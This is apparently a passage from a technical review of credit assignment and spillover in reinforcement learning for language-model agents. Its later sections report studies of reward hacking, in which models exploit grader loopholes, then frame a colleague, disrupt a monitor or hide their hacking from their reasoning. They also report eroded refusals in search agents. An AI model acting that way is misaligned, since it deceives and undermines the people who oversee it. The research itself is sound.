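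That condition is hard to guarantee for an early decision. Once the agent has asked a question, every later response follows a different text, so the same random numbers can produce different words. Surio and colleagues show that if the alternative changes the next-token probabilities by at most ε at each of *L* later positions, the two results differ with probability at most 2*L*ε. This worst-case bound grows with the length of the continuation. With 4,000 tokens left, even ε = 0.0001 allows the results to differ up to 80% of the time.

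In their main experiment, which allowed at most four searches per question, sharing the luck reduced the variance to about 43% of what it was with independent luck. This is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many pairs, which is useful but far less than the gain in the table's best cases. When they allowed eight searches, the correlation between the twins' results fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

### Results with TWICE

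Surio and colleagues compared credit methods on seven question-answering benchmarks. They also checked the credit itself on 612 decisions whose estimated advantage was at least 0.05 in absolute value, using 128 extra continuations per decision to estimate the advantage. "Independent replay" is their version of the method by Li and colleagues. Scores are the average share of exactly correct answers.

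| Method | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO | Credit with the wrong sign | Score, 3B model | Score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 42.0% |
| Independent replay | 1.7 | 21.7% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| VinePPO | 3.2 | 18.6% | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TWICE | 1.7 | 6.9% | 42.7% | 46.5% |

TWICE beat GRPO by 5.3 points with the smaller model and 4.5 with the larger one. GRPO with twice as many episodes gained only 0.7 points at either size, so TWICE's extra tokens don't explain the difference.

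The fall in wrong-sign credit from 21.7% to 6.9% partly reflects more ties, which count as neither right nor wrong. Twins tied in 71% of training pairs, compared with 48% for independent replays. If a coin flip settled every tie, a single pair would give the right sign with probability (1 + Δ)/2 whether or not it shared its luck. Shared luck helps when many pairs are added up, because ties add nothing to the total, while false gains and losses have to cancel out. In a small artificial search task, one pair gave the right sign about 56% of the time with either method. With 16 pairs, twins gave the right sign 89% of the time and independent replays 76%.

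With the same rule for choosing decisions but independent random numbers, the smaller model scored 41.2%. Sharing the random numbers therefore accounts for about 1.5 points of the 5.3-point improvement, and the rest came from replaying well-chosen decisions.

On questions that need several searches, agents trained with GRPO stopped searching too soon and gave a wrong answer 19.0 times per 100 questions, compared with 8.8 for agents trained with TWICE. An early answer is sometimes right by luck, and GRPO then reinforces the decision to stop early.

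TWICE is less practical for the first turn because a twin at turn 1 must replay the whole rest of the episode, while a twin at the last turn replays almost nothing. The method therefore chooses each decision with a probability proportional to the square root of a ratio, the predicted chance of a different result divided by the compute the replay needs. In a 20-turn episode where every turn takes the same compute and has the same predicted chance, it would replay turn 1 about 4.5 times less often than turn 20. This uses compute efficiently for the episode as a whole, but not for a developer who cares most about how the agent begins.

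The tools must also be deterministic, or the trainer must store their replies and return the same reply to the same request. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, TWICE's lead over independent replay fell from 2.4 to 1.7 points. The credit stayed correct on average but became noisier. A help desk would need a simulated customer, because a real one can't be replayed. The trainer would also have to replay that customer's random numbers and the tool faults, as Sakib's paired episodes do.

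### Predicting what another action would have brought

If the trainer can't replay the environment, a learned model might predict what would have happened after a different action. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) test this on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where an agent jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles that appear at random. An ordinary world model would have to generate a new sequence of obstacles. Their *counterfactual world model* also receives the actual run as input, and predicts what would have happened with the same obstacles if the dinosaur had jumped instead of standing still.

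Their training method, REINFORCE Look Back, generates several alternative continuations in this way from a point in a real episode and uses their average return as the baseline for the action the agent took. A run of difficult obstacles lowers both the real return and the baseline, so subtracting the baseline removes much of the effect of luck. If the predictions are exact and the environment's randomness doesn't depend on the agent's policy, the gradient estimate is still correct on average.

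In 2021, Mesnard and colleagues proposed baselines that use information from after the decision to separate skill from luck. Such a baseline must not reveal which action the agent took. For example, the customer's answer about the lamp reveals that the agent asked, so a baseline that treats the answer as luck would subtract part of the benefit of asking. Their method therefore includes a penalty to discourage such leaks. In 2023, Meulemans and colleagues judged each action's contribution by whether the agent would still have received the reward if it had acted differently. Both methods learn a model or critic to approximate the outcome that was not observed.

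Some luck changes the return by the same amount whatever the agent does, and some changes how much the agent's actions matter. Kim and colleagues prove that their method reduces variance when the first kind is large enough compared with the second. With groups of four, the proof requires the first kind's standard deviation to be at least 3.8 times the second's.

Pass/fail tasks can easily miss this threshold. In the lamp example, a breakdown of the order tool also removes the difference between good and bad actions. Both standard deviations, as the paper defines them, are then 0.27. The variance may still fall, as it did when Sakib paired episodes with the same tool faults, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

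In the dinosaur game, agents trained with exact counterfactuals hit 3.3% of obstacles, those trained with the learned model hit 3.8%, and those trained with independent alternatives from the real game hit 7.3%. The last rate varied widely across the 15 training runs (standard deviation 14 points), so a few failed runs may account for much of the gap. The other experiments were simple one-step choices. In one, the counterfactual model became easier to learn than an ordinary world model as the environment grew noisier.

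Language-model agents are a harder case, and Kim and colleagues did not test them. If the agent guessed instead of asking the customer a question, the episode may show that the order tool was working that day, but it may not show how the customer would have answered. The model must then predict that answer. Unlike an imperfect twin, an imperfect prediction can bias the gradient, and Kim and colleagues show that the possible bias grows with the model's error.

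### Hindsight and critics

Hindsight methods work backwards from success. Half of all lamp episodes open with a question, but of those that pass, 0.35/0.60 = 58% do. The ratio of these two shares is 1.17, the same as asking's pass rate of 0.70 divided by the average of 0.60. In general, if *h* is the probability of an action among successful episodes and π is its usual probability,

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{pass})}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{q_a}{m}$$

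where *q<sub>a</sub>* is the pass rate after the action. A ratio above 1 means the action helps. Estimating it by counting episodes is no easier than estimating Δ.

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, avoids the counting by using the model's own probabilities. It adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action (the hindsight probability). This should be divided by the action's probability without knowledge of the outcome, but they consider that too hard to compute, so they divide by the average hindsight probability over all turns of the episode.

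This shortcut can favor routine actions. Suppose the model assigns the account lookup a probability of 0.9 whether or not it is given the outcome, while being told that the episode succeeded raises the question's probability from 0.3 to 0.5. The correct ratios are 1.0 for the lookup and 1.67 for the question. If these are the only two turns, HCAPO divides each hindsight probability by their average, 0.7, which gives 1.29 for the lookup and 0.71 for the question. The method limits this error by ignoring negative hindsight signals in successful episodes, and it keeps the ordinary GRPO weight.

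HCAPO nevertheless worked well on familiar tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 66.1% with GRPO to 73.8% with HCAPO on WebShop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. The model can probably predict which household actions lead to a clean plate on a table, but it may be much worse at predicting whether an early question to a customer helps.

Jiang and colleagues convert actions into numerical representations of their meaning, so that two wordings of the same question count as nearly the same action. Their method then favors actions whose meaning is more typical of successful episodes. Pooling similar actions reduces noise, but it can also blur important distinctions, such as between a useful question and a pointless one.

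A critic, like the one PPO trains, would also remove later luck if its estimates were accurate. But it learns from the same noisy scores, and an error of 0.10 is as large as the advantage of asking about the lamp. Random errors average out over many situations, but a critic that consistently underrates conversations that contain questions will train the agent not to ask.

Jiang and colleagues found that PPO stayed more stable than GRPO as episodes got longer but learned more slowly, because its critic needed time to become useful. In the search experiments by Surio and colleagues, the smaller model scored 34.9% with PPO, less than with GRPO. Adding twin credit raised it to 40.6%.

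Methods that judge actions from transcripts alone face a deeper problem, because the same transcripts and scores can arise whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose an agent asks half its customers a question and guesses for the others, choosing based on a detail missing from the saved transcripts, and passes every time. If it would have failed with the customers it questioned had it not asked, then asking raises the pass rate by 0.5 on average. If instead the other customers would have given up when asked, then asking lowers the pass rate by 0.5 on average. Zhang proves this point in general form, and argues that credit estimates from critics, judges and similar models are only predictions until someone checks them against real continuations.

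### Rewards closer to the decision

A trainer can also give rewards sooner. A *process reward model* scores each step, usually after learning from labelled examples, and a language-model judge can do the same from written instructions. A reward given at turn 1 isn't affected by luck in the next twenty turns. Tan and colleagues point out that process reward models need expensive human labels and may generalize poorly to unfamiliar tasks.

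Step rewards can change both how clearly the agent learns and what it learns. If a judge gives a point for every clarifying question, the agent may ask which lamp the customer wants even when she has given the item number. If the question annoys her, the final score falls, but the agent still earns the point for asking. Methods that assign credit for the final score more accurately to each decision still train the agent to raise that score.

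In the software experiments by Li and colleagues, step rewards based on a scoring rubric raised the share of solved tasks from 36.4% to 39.1%, and replay raised it to 41.7%, though the replay run used about 38% more computing time than the rubric run. The two approaches can also work together. Surio and colleagues tested IGPO, which rewards a turn for raising the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. IGPO alone beat GRPO by 1.3 points, and adding its rewards to TWICE gained another 0.4 points.

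A simpler option is to keep the real outcome but count only the part that comes soon after the decision. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, did this for an agent's memory by training a model to write notes about an opponent after each game of poker or rock–paper–scissors. A second, fixed model used the notes in the next game. Each set of notes could affect all later games, but they scored it only by the next one.

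The short window was chosen because later poker hands depend on new, random cards. Agents trained with it won an average of 2.03 chips per game over five games of poker. When the reward was the total from all later games, the average was 0.61 and training often collapsed. Without any memory, the player lost 1.36 chips per game.

Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to luck in later games. That is plausible, but the training episodes contained only three games, so even the longer reward covered at most two games. All attempts in a group also received the same cards at the same stage, which should have removed some of the luck. Cards can still affect attempts differently if the notes from those attempts lead to different play, and the model's sampling adds more noise.

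A short-window reward also misses benefits that arrive after the window ends. Suppose a set of notes advises the player to call one large bet to find out whether the opponent bluffs. The player may lose chips in the next game and win many more in later games, but the short-window reward counts only the loss. Similarly, a reward at turn 5 can't teach the agent to make a choice at turn 1 that first helps at turn 20. BudgetMix, the training with varied turn limits, avoids this particular problem because it shortens the whole episode and still scores the real result.

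### Decisions with no effect on the score

Better credit assignment makes an early decision's effect easier to detect by reducing noise, but the expected gradient on a two-way choice is still *p*(1 − *p*)Δ. If both options have the same expected reward, Δ is zero and a perfect method doesn't push the agent towards either one. The agent's behaviour should then stay closer to that of its starting model, because there is less random drift.

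In a training episode from Surio and colleagues, the agent had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It had already found enough to answer, but it searched once more before answering correctly. Its twin skipped that search and also answered correctly, so the extra search got a twin credit of zero. An independent replay had given the same search a credit of +1 by luck. Zero was the right credit for a pass/fail reward, but it gave the agent no reason to stop making unnecessary searches.

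To discourage useless searches, the developer has to change the reward. When Surio and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the score for every search, skipping a useless search became worth 0.05. Under this reward, agents trained with TWICE searched less than agents trained with GRPO (1.92 versus 2.41 searches per question) and answered more accurately. TWICE's clearer credit assignment helped the agents learn from the penalty.

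Better credit assignment also barely helps the agent learn an option it almost never tries. If the agent asks about the lamp in 0.1% of episodes, the expected gradient is still only 0.0002. A forced replay could show that asking is much better, but TWICE and the method by Li and colleagues use the replay only to score the original action, not to train the model to imitate the alternative. To make asking common enough to learn from, the developer would have to add examples of it before outcome training or encourage it in the prompt.

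Assigning credit with less noise also makes an agent learn a grader's flaws faster. If the reward favors skipping the customer's confirmation, the agent will learn sooner to skip it.

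## How training on other steps and tasks changes early decisions

Training can change an early decision that has no effect on the score, because all turns share the same weights. Updates from other turns add noise to the decision at turn 1, and they can also push it consistently in one direction. For example, if training teaches the agent to handle a failed tool call at turn 12, every update may also make it slightly less likely to ask a question at turn 1. This is *spillover*, a change in one behaviour that results from training on another.

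### A first-order formula

Let *z* again be the log-odds of asking at turn 1. Suppose the trainer updates the model on a single later turn, where the agent took action *a<sub>t</sub>* in situation *s<sub>t</sub>* and the action got weight Â. With learning rate α, the weights change by αÂ∇log π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*). For a small step, the change in *z* is approximately the dot product of this change with the gradient of *z*:

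$$\delta z \approx \alpha\,\hat A\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta z,\ \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big\rangle$$

The dot product, in angle brackets, measures how much the two gradients overlap. Reinforcing the later action makes asking more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Routine turns, where the agent's choices don't affect the score, have an expected gradient of zero, so averaged over many episodes they don't change its behavior on other turns. A consistent change in behavior on turn 1 must come from turns or tasks where the agent's choices do affect the score.

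*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses a version of this formula that adds up the effects of all training prompts. If each prompt had its own weights, the overlaps between prompts would be zero and there would be no spillover. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) splits the overlap into two parts, one of which depends on how similarly the model represents the two situations internally. Training on one situation should therefore affect another more if the model represents them similarly.

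### An agent that learns to persist

Suppose a tool fails at turn 8 of every episode. The agent can persist or stop and ask the customer what to do, and it does each half the time. Persisting gives a pass rate 0.3 higher than asking, so the expected gradient on the log-odds of persisting is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. At turn 1, the agent can ask the customer which lamp she means or check her saved basket. Both work equally well, so the expected gradient from the turn-1 choice is zero.

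Asking at turn 1 and stopping at turn 8 both hand the conversation back to the customer, so training the agent to persist might make it ask less. Suppose the gradients for persisting and asking have the same length and a cosine of −0.2, where the cosine measures overlap on a scale from −1 to 1. The log-odds of asking then fall by a fifth as much as the log-odds of persisting rise. If training raises persistence from 50% to 95%, asking at turn 1 falls from 50% to about 36%. With a cosine of −0.02, it falls only to about 49%.

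Now suppose asking does help, by Δ. At the start, the gradient toward asking is 0.25Δ, and the spillover against it is 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.015. The two balance when Δ is 0.06, which is about the effect of the stock-list choice after 20 turns. Spillover can therefore outweigh a real benefit if luck in later steps makes that benefit small enough. But the spillover shrinks once the agent nearly always persists, and the benefit of asking can then slowly reverse the change.

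The numbers in this example are invented, and outcome training doesn't always make agents more stubborn. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. For locks that change 5% of the time, GRPO lowered the model's preference for the hammer from 22% to 10% after the key failed once, and raised it from 56% to 77% after the key failed twice. Both changes were improvements. An agent that learns when to persist, rather than to persist more in general, may carry little of that persistence over to turn 1.

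### Evidence that decisions affect each other

The same puzzles also provide strong evidence of spillover. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made switching tools rare in the pretraining data, 53 of 210 training runs learned to switch for all nine rules tested, 138 learned to switch for none, and only 19 fell in between. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

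An option that an agent never tries produces no gradient of its own, so the agent must have learned it from training on the other rules. Similarly, an agent that never asks about lamps might learn to do so from tasks where it sometimes asks questions. The agent still needs enough successes in some part of its training. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of groups with a successful switch was about 35. When switching was too rare for any run to learn it, training made it even rarer.

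The nine rules had the same structure and used a small, fixed vocabulary, and the models had at most 85 million parameters. Spillover between real tasks is probably less complete.

In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested spillover between turns in the household game ALFWorld. They took one gradient step on one turn and measured how the probability of an action at another turn changed. The probability shifted noticeably, and it shifted most when the same action appeared in both situations.

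They propose that this is why agents keep repeating useless actions after GRPO, even though some of these repetitions are more common in failed episodes. If an agent takes a harmful action with probability *q*, and the action lowers the pass rate by *r*, the expected gradient against it is *q*(1 − *q*)*r*. Training on similar but useful actions can make the harmful one more likely. With *r* = 0.2 and a constant upward push of 0.03, the gradient against the action is stronger than the push only while *q* is between 18% and 82%. An action that starts in that range settles at about 18%, but one that starts above 82% becomes nearly certain. In practice, the push should weaken as the agent masters the useful actions.

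Spillover can also suppress a behaviour. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, the chance that a rewarded answer was wrong averaged 12.8%. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%, because the grader penalized that answer on the other 63 problems. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the average ended at 16.0%, although results varied widely and the median was below the starting value. With separate weights for each problem, the number of problems that shared an accepted wrong answer made almost no difference.

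The direction of the change also depended on the learning rate. But at every learning rate where training converged, wrong answers ended up more common when more problems accepted them.

In larger models, the gradients from different turns seem to overlap little on average. *DivOPD* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.003 to 0.02 between gradients in agents that were learning from a teacher model. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports that gradients for the same capability align well, while those for reasoning and tool use are largely unrelated. Small overlaps can still add up. If the updates from 20 later turns each have a cosine of 0.02 with turn 1's update, and all change turn 1 in the same direction, their combined effect is 40% of the effect of one equally large update from turn 1 itself.

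*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect less spillover from GRPO than from supervised fine-tuning. If every response's gradient contains the same component, GRPO cancels it because the weights within a group add up to zero, whereas supervised fine-tuning keeps it. But the gradient toward a habit doesn't cancel if the habit is more common in passing episodes than in failing ones, so this argument doesn't rule out spillover from learned persistence.

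### Goals that carry over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how one stage of training affects what an agent learns in the next. They used PPO to train agents with small image-processing networks to reach a target object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained some agents on a different target in a second stage. The main analysis covered 108 training pipelines, and adding distracting objects brought the total to 298 agents. They tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

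The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually influenced these choices more than color, so an agent trained to reach a red cross tended to prefer other crosses to other red objects. Preferences from the first stage also persisted when the second stage's target shared no features with the first stage's target.

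Their method for predicting these preferences, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's millions of weights with ten numbers, **w**, one for each color or shape. If the vector φ lists an object's features, its value is

$$v = \phi\cdot S\mathbf{w}$$

The matrix *S* describes how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The predicted chance of reaching a lone object rises with the object's value. The method simulates each training stage by policy gradient on these ten numbers, starting from where the previous stage ended.

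Suppose, for simplicity, that all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at zero, and training stops when the values of the target's features add up to 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A black cross then starts at 2, so training on it in a second stage adds only 2 more, split equally between black and cross. The final values are 3 for cross, 2 for red and 1 for black. Without the first stage, black and cross would each have ended at 2. The first stage therefore leaves the agent with a preference for red, strengthens its preference for crosses and limits what it learns about black. Brown and Young observed all three effects in their trained agents.

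The method could predict the preferences of agents with two stages of training after being fitted only to agents with one. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method. The experiments used one kind of network and one random seed per pipeline. The results support the idea that a model's existing tendencies influence what it learns from later training, but they don't show how strong this effect is in language models.

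### Effects of learning to game a grader

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a test program report success. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking in production coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this result with open models (Olmo and GPT-OSS, with 7 to 120 billion parameters) on programming tasks whose graders had known loopholes.

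In one setup, the prompt described the loopholes but told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway in most runs. In a second setup, the prompt gave no hints, but the experimenters first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the loopholes. Both Olmo models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but the GPT-OSS models didn't. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards in the second setup.

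| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, framing a colleague accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points, so the average makes the change look broader than it was. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model clearly misbehaved more than its comparison model. The result for the smaller model was less clear because its comparison model had also become somewhat worse.

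The invented documents alone raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt hints, misalignment rose significantly in three of the four models but fell in GPT-OSS-120B.

With a stronger KL penalty, models more often used a loophole without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Golechha and colleagues suggest that this might also limit the broader effects. The models learned to hack consistently but did not always misbehave more broadly.

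### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests why learning to cheat on programming tests might make a model more willing to frame a colleague. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, because predicting text requires modelling the people in it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, so each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

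Suppose a model has learned a careful character and a hasty one. The careful one asks about unclear requests 80% of the time and persists after tool errors 30% of the time. The hasty one asks 20% of the time and persists 60% of the time. If the model gives the two equal weight, it asks half the time. A training example of persistence is twice as likely to come from the hasty character, so it raises that character's weight to two thirds, and asking falls to 40%. After five such examples, asking is down to 22%. Real updates are usually much smaller, but the calculation shows how persisting late in a task could be closely linked to asking early on.

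Marks and colleagues cite *inoculation prompting* as evidence. Training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can make it express a desire to harm people. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, this broader effect disappears, even though the code is the same. On their account, writing insecure code on request is evidence of following instructions, not of malice. They also cite work that found a feature in GPT-4o active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how much the model misbehaved.

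*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of selection clearly in a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused the same questions when they were labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the questions labelled A made the model open almost every response as Alice, even on those labelled B, where this opening led it to refuse. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B.

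This shows that selection can happen, but the experimenters deliberately built the two characters into the model. Ordinary training may also create new behaviour instead of selecting an existing character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they expect much more post-training could make it less accurate. They also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

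The account can also fit almost any result after the fact. When a model that cheats on tests becomes malicious, one can say that training selected a malicious character, or a harmless opportunist when it doesn't. The inconsistent results of Golechha and colleagues fit either explanation. A stronger test would measure the model's characters before training and use those measurements to predict which behaviours will change together.

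### Lock-in from early success

Training can also favor a behavior because the agent happened to use it successfully early on. When two openings are equally good, as in the earlier example, exact gradient steps increase the lead of the one that starts out more common. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this for a mixture of fixed policies. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, simulated a similar toy model with randomly sampled episodes. Even when two equally good options started with the same probability, early luck led some runs to strongly favor one and some the other.

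Training can initially favor the more common option even if it earns less reward. Geodesic considers a model that can complete a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat for a reward of 1. Suppose the model starts with a 20% chance of completing the task honestly, a 2% chance of cheating and a 78% chance of failing. Its average reward is 0.18, so the expected gradient is 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124 on the logit for honesty and 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.016 on the logit for cheating. Honesty therefore increases faster at first. But once the model almost never fails, its average reward is about 0.8, so only cheating has a positive advantage and, with enough further training, it takes over.

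Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. A model might complete a task either to help the user or to get a high score, and if the actions are the same, both motives earn the same reward. In Geodesic's simulation, the motive that was more common at the start became dominant. The models performed identically during training but behaved differently on new tasks.

Geodesic presents these simulations as aids to intuition, not proof that language models behave this way. Li and colleagues derive two limits on lock-in. When two equally rewarded options have separate logits, the log of their probability ratio, π₁/π₂, grows at a rate proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − *V*), where *V* is the pass rate, so growth slows as the pass rate nears 100%. With a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward keeps the starting ratio exactly. Lock-in therefore depends on the path training takes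 and on how the model represents its options.

### When to expect spillover

Training on other steps and tasks should change an early decision most when many tasks reward the same habit, the early situation resembles those tasks, and the early decision itself produces little gradient. The effect should be weaker when tasks reward opposite habits or the agent can easily tell the situations apart. For example, an agent may learn to keep trying after a timeout without becoming less willing to ask about an unclear request.

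How far a trained behavior spreads also depends on the trait. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, then tested them on others. Sycophancy spread almost completely to the new topics, while unsafe advice spread less. Changing the learning rate or weight decay reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned on the original topic. Updating only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice even when the model had learned it well on the original topic, but didn't do so for sycophancy. The same numbers may not apply to reinforcement learning, but the experiment shows that spillover can differ greatly between traits in the same model.

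### Distinguishing spillover from drift

Repeated runs with different seeds can reveal random drift, but they don't always separate it from spillover, which can also vary between seeds. In the puzzle experiments, some agents learned to switch tools everywhere, while others trained with the same settings never did.

It is also not enough to find that related decisions change together within a run, because drift in the shared weights can cause this too.

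A better test is to change what training rewards at the later turn. In the persistence example, the developer could train one set of agents on tasks where persisting after an error works and another on tasks where stopping to ask works, keeping everything else the same. If learning to persist causes the change at turn 1, the first set should ask less often at turn 1 than the second. The developer could also exclude the turns after tool errors from the training update. If the agents' rate of asking at turn 1 still falls by the same amount, learning to persist at those later turns probably isn't the cause.

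## Which dispositions outcome training controls

Before a long training run, a developer may want to predict whether outcome training will set a disposition or leave it roughly as earlier training made it. The formulas for the gradient and its noise suggest four questions:

1. Does the choice change the measured outcome? A habit that matters to the customer but not to the grader gets no gradient of its own.
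2. Does the starting model try both options? If it nearly always does the same thing, the gradient is tiny.
3. Are there enough episodes to detect the effect? The number needed grows as 1/Δ².
4. Does the effect have the same sign across tasks? If the habit helps on some tasks and hurts on others, the evidence partly cancels.

If every answer is yes, outcome training should control the disposition. Otherwise the disposition may still change through drift or spillover, but its own effect on the score won't be the main reason. The developer can check much of this in advance by counting how often the starting model takes each option and measuring Δ on several kinds of task.

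The table applies the questions to seven early behaviours. Most cells are judgments about typical agent tasks with a pass/fail score. The last column shows whether the expected result rests on experiments or only on the argument.

| Early behaviour | Changes the score? | Both options tried? | Detectable? | Same sign across tasks? | Expected result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a clarifying question | Yes, if requests are unclear | Depends on the model | Often | No, it wastes a turn on clear requests | More asking, including where it isn't needed | Measured |
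| Reading documentation | Yes, for unfamiliar tools | Usually | Often, for unfamiliar tools | Mixed | Moderate control | Inferred |
| Making a backup | Rarely | Sometimes | Seldom | Mostly | Little control, or pressure against it | Inferred |
| Checking authorization | Only if the grader looks for it | Depends on the model | Seldom | Mostly | Little control, or pressure against it | Inferred |
| Choosing a plan | Yes, often strongly | Usually | Yes, if the same choice recurs | Depends on the choice | Strong control of choices that many tasks share | Measured in single answers, inferred for agents |
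| Declining a task | Only if the reward counts safety | Rarely on harmless tasks | Yes, with a safety reward | No, harmful and harmless requests differ | Mostly inherited unless the developer rewards it | Measured |
| Stating uncertainty | Lowers it if it replaces an answer | Usually | Often | Yes | More guessing | Inferred |

The entry for plans is based on the experiment by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, in which training raised the share of answers with a helpful opening from 14% to 65%. The evidence is weaker for agents, because the GRPO-trained agents that Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested improved mainly at recovering from errors.

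### Clarifying questions

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to work with users who make incomplete requests. They scored each response by simulating the next few turns of the conversation, with another language model as the user. The reward combined the quality of the final product, a penalty for length and a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

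Simulating later turns of the conversation made a large difference to how questions scored. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response writes code at once and makes several choices the user didn't specify. The other asks about those choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. A score for task success alone gave both responses zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher.

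Wu, Galley and colleagues then took a model trained only on coding conversations and tested it on questions about a text, some of them ambiguous.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |

The log-odds of asking rose by about 1.75 on ambiguous questions and 1.28 on clear ones. Most of the change was therefore a general increase in asking, and the rest came from asking more selectively. One would expect this from a habit that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In a separate trial with 201 people, users were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model and finished 10.4% sooner, though some complained that it asked for information they had already given.

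This is good evidence that training can change how often a model asks questions. It is weaker evidence about pure outcome rewards, because the judge's engagement rating may have directly rewarded asking questions.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward. The agent had to write a Python function from an incomplete description and could question a simulated user for up to ten rounds. It received a reward of 0 or 1 only at the end, based on ten hidden tests. Without further training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 6.9% of the tasks without a conversation and 22.4% with one. If a single decision had an effect that large, about 40 episodes per option would be enough to detect it.

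Training on comparisons between whole conversations raised success to 34.4%, and adding credit for each turn raised it to 40.4%. The critic that assigned this credit was given the correct function, so it could check whether a question was about something the description had left out. When the critic didn't have the function, success was 31.2%. Zhou and colleagues trained on recorded conversations and didn't report how often the agent asked questions, so some of the gain may have come from better code.

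### Declining a task

Training search agents can test what happens to a disposition that the reward ignores. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool. The reward depended on the answer and its format. The training questions came from ordinary question-answering datasets, which gave the agent little or no reason to refuse or stop refusing.

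Under normal conditions, the trained models refused harmful requests about as firmly as their starting models. Under a simple stress test, however, the trained models complied much more readily and made more unsafe searches. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward for accurate answers, which favors searches that closely follow the user's request. Such searches help with factual questions, but they are unsafe when the request is harmful.

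The models changed in the same direction across two model families and several sizes, which fits spillover better than random drift. The erosion was usually larger with GRPO than with PPO, and Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because GRPO gives every token equal credit. A developer who checked only the refusal rate would have missed the erosion. A penalty on the model's internal representation of harmful searches restored the original level of safety without lowering accuracy.

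When the reward includes safety, training changes refusals directly. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on one safety benchmark to 0.66, compared with 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. It also raised another model's refusal rates in high-risk areas.

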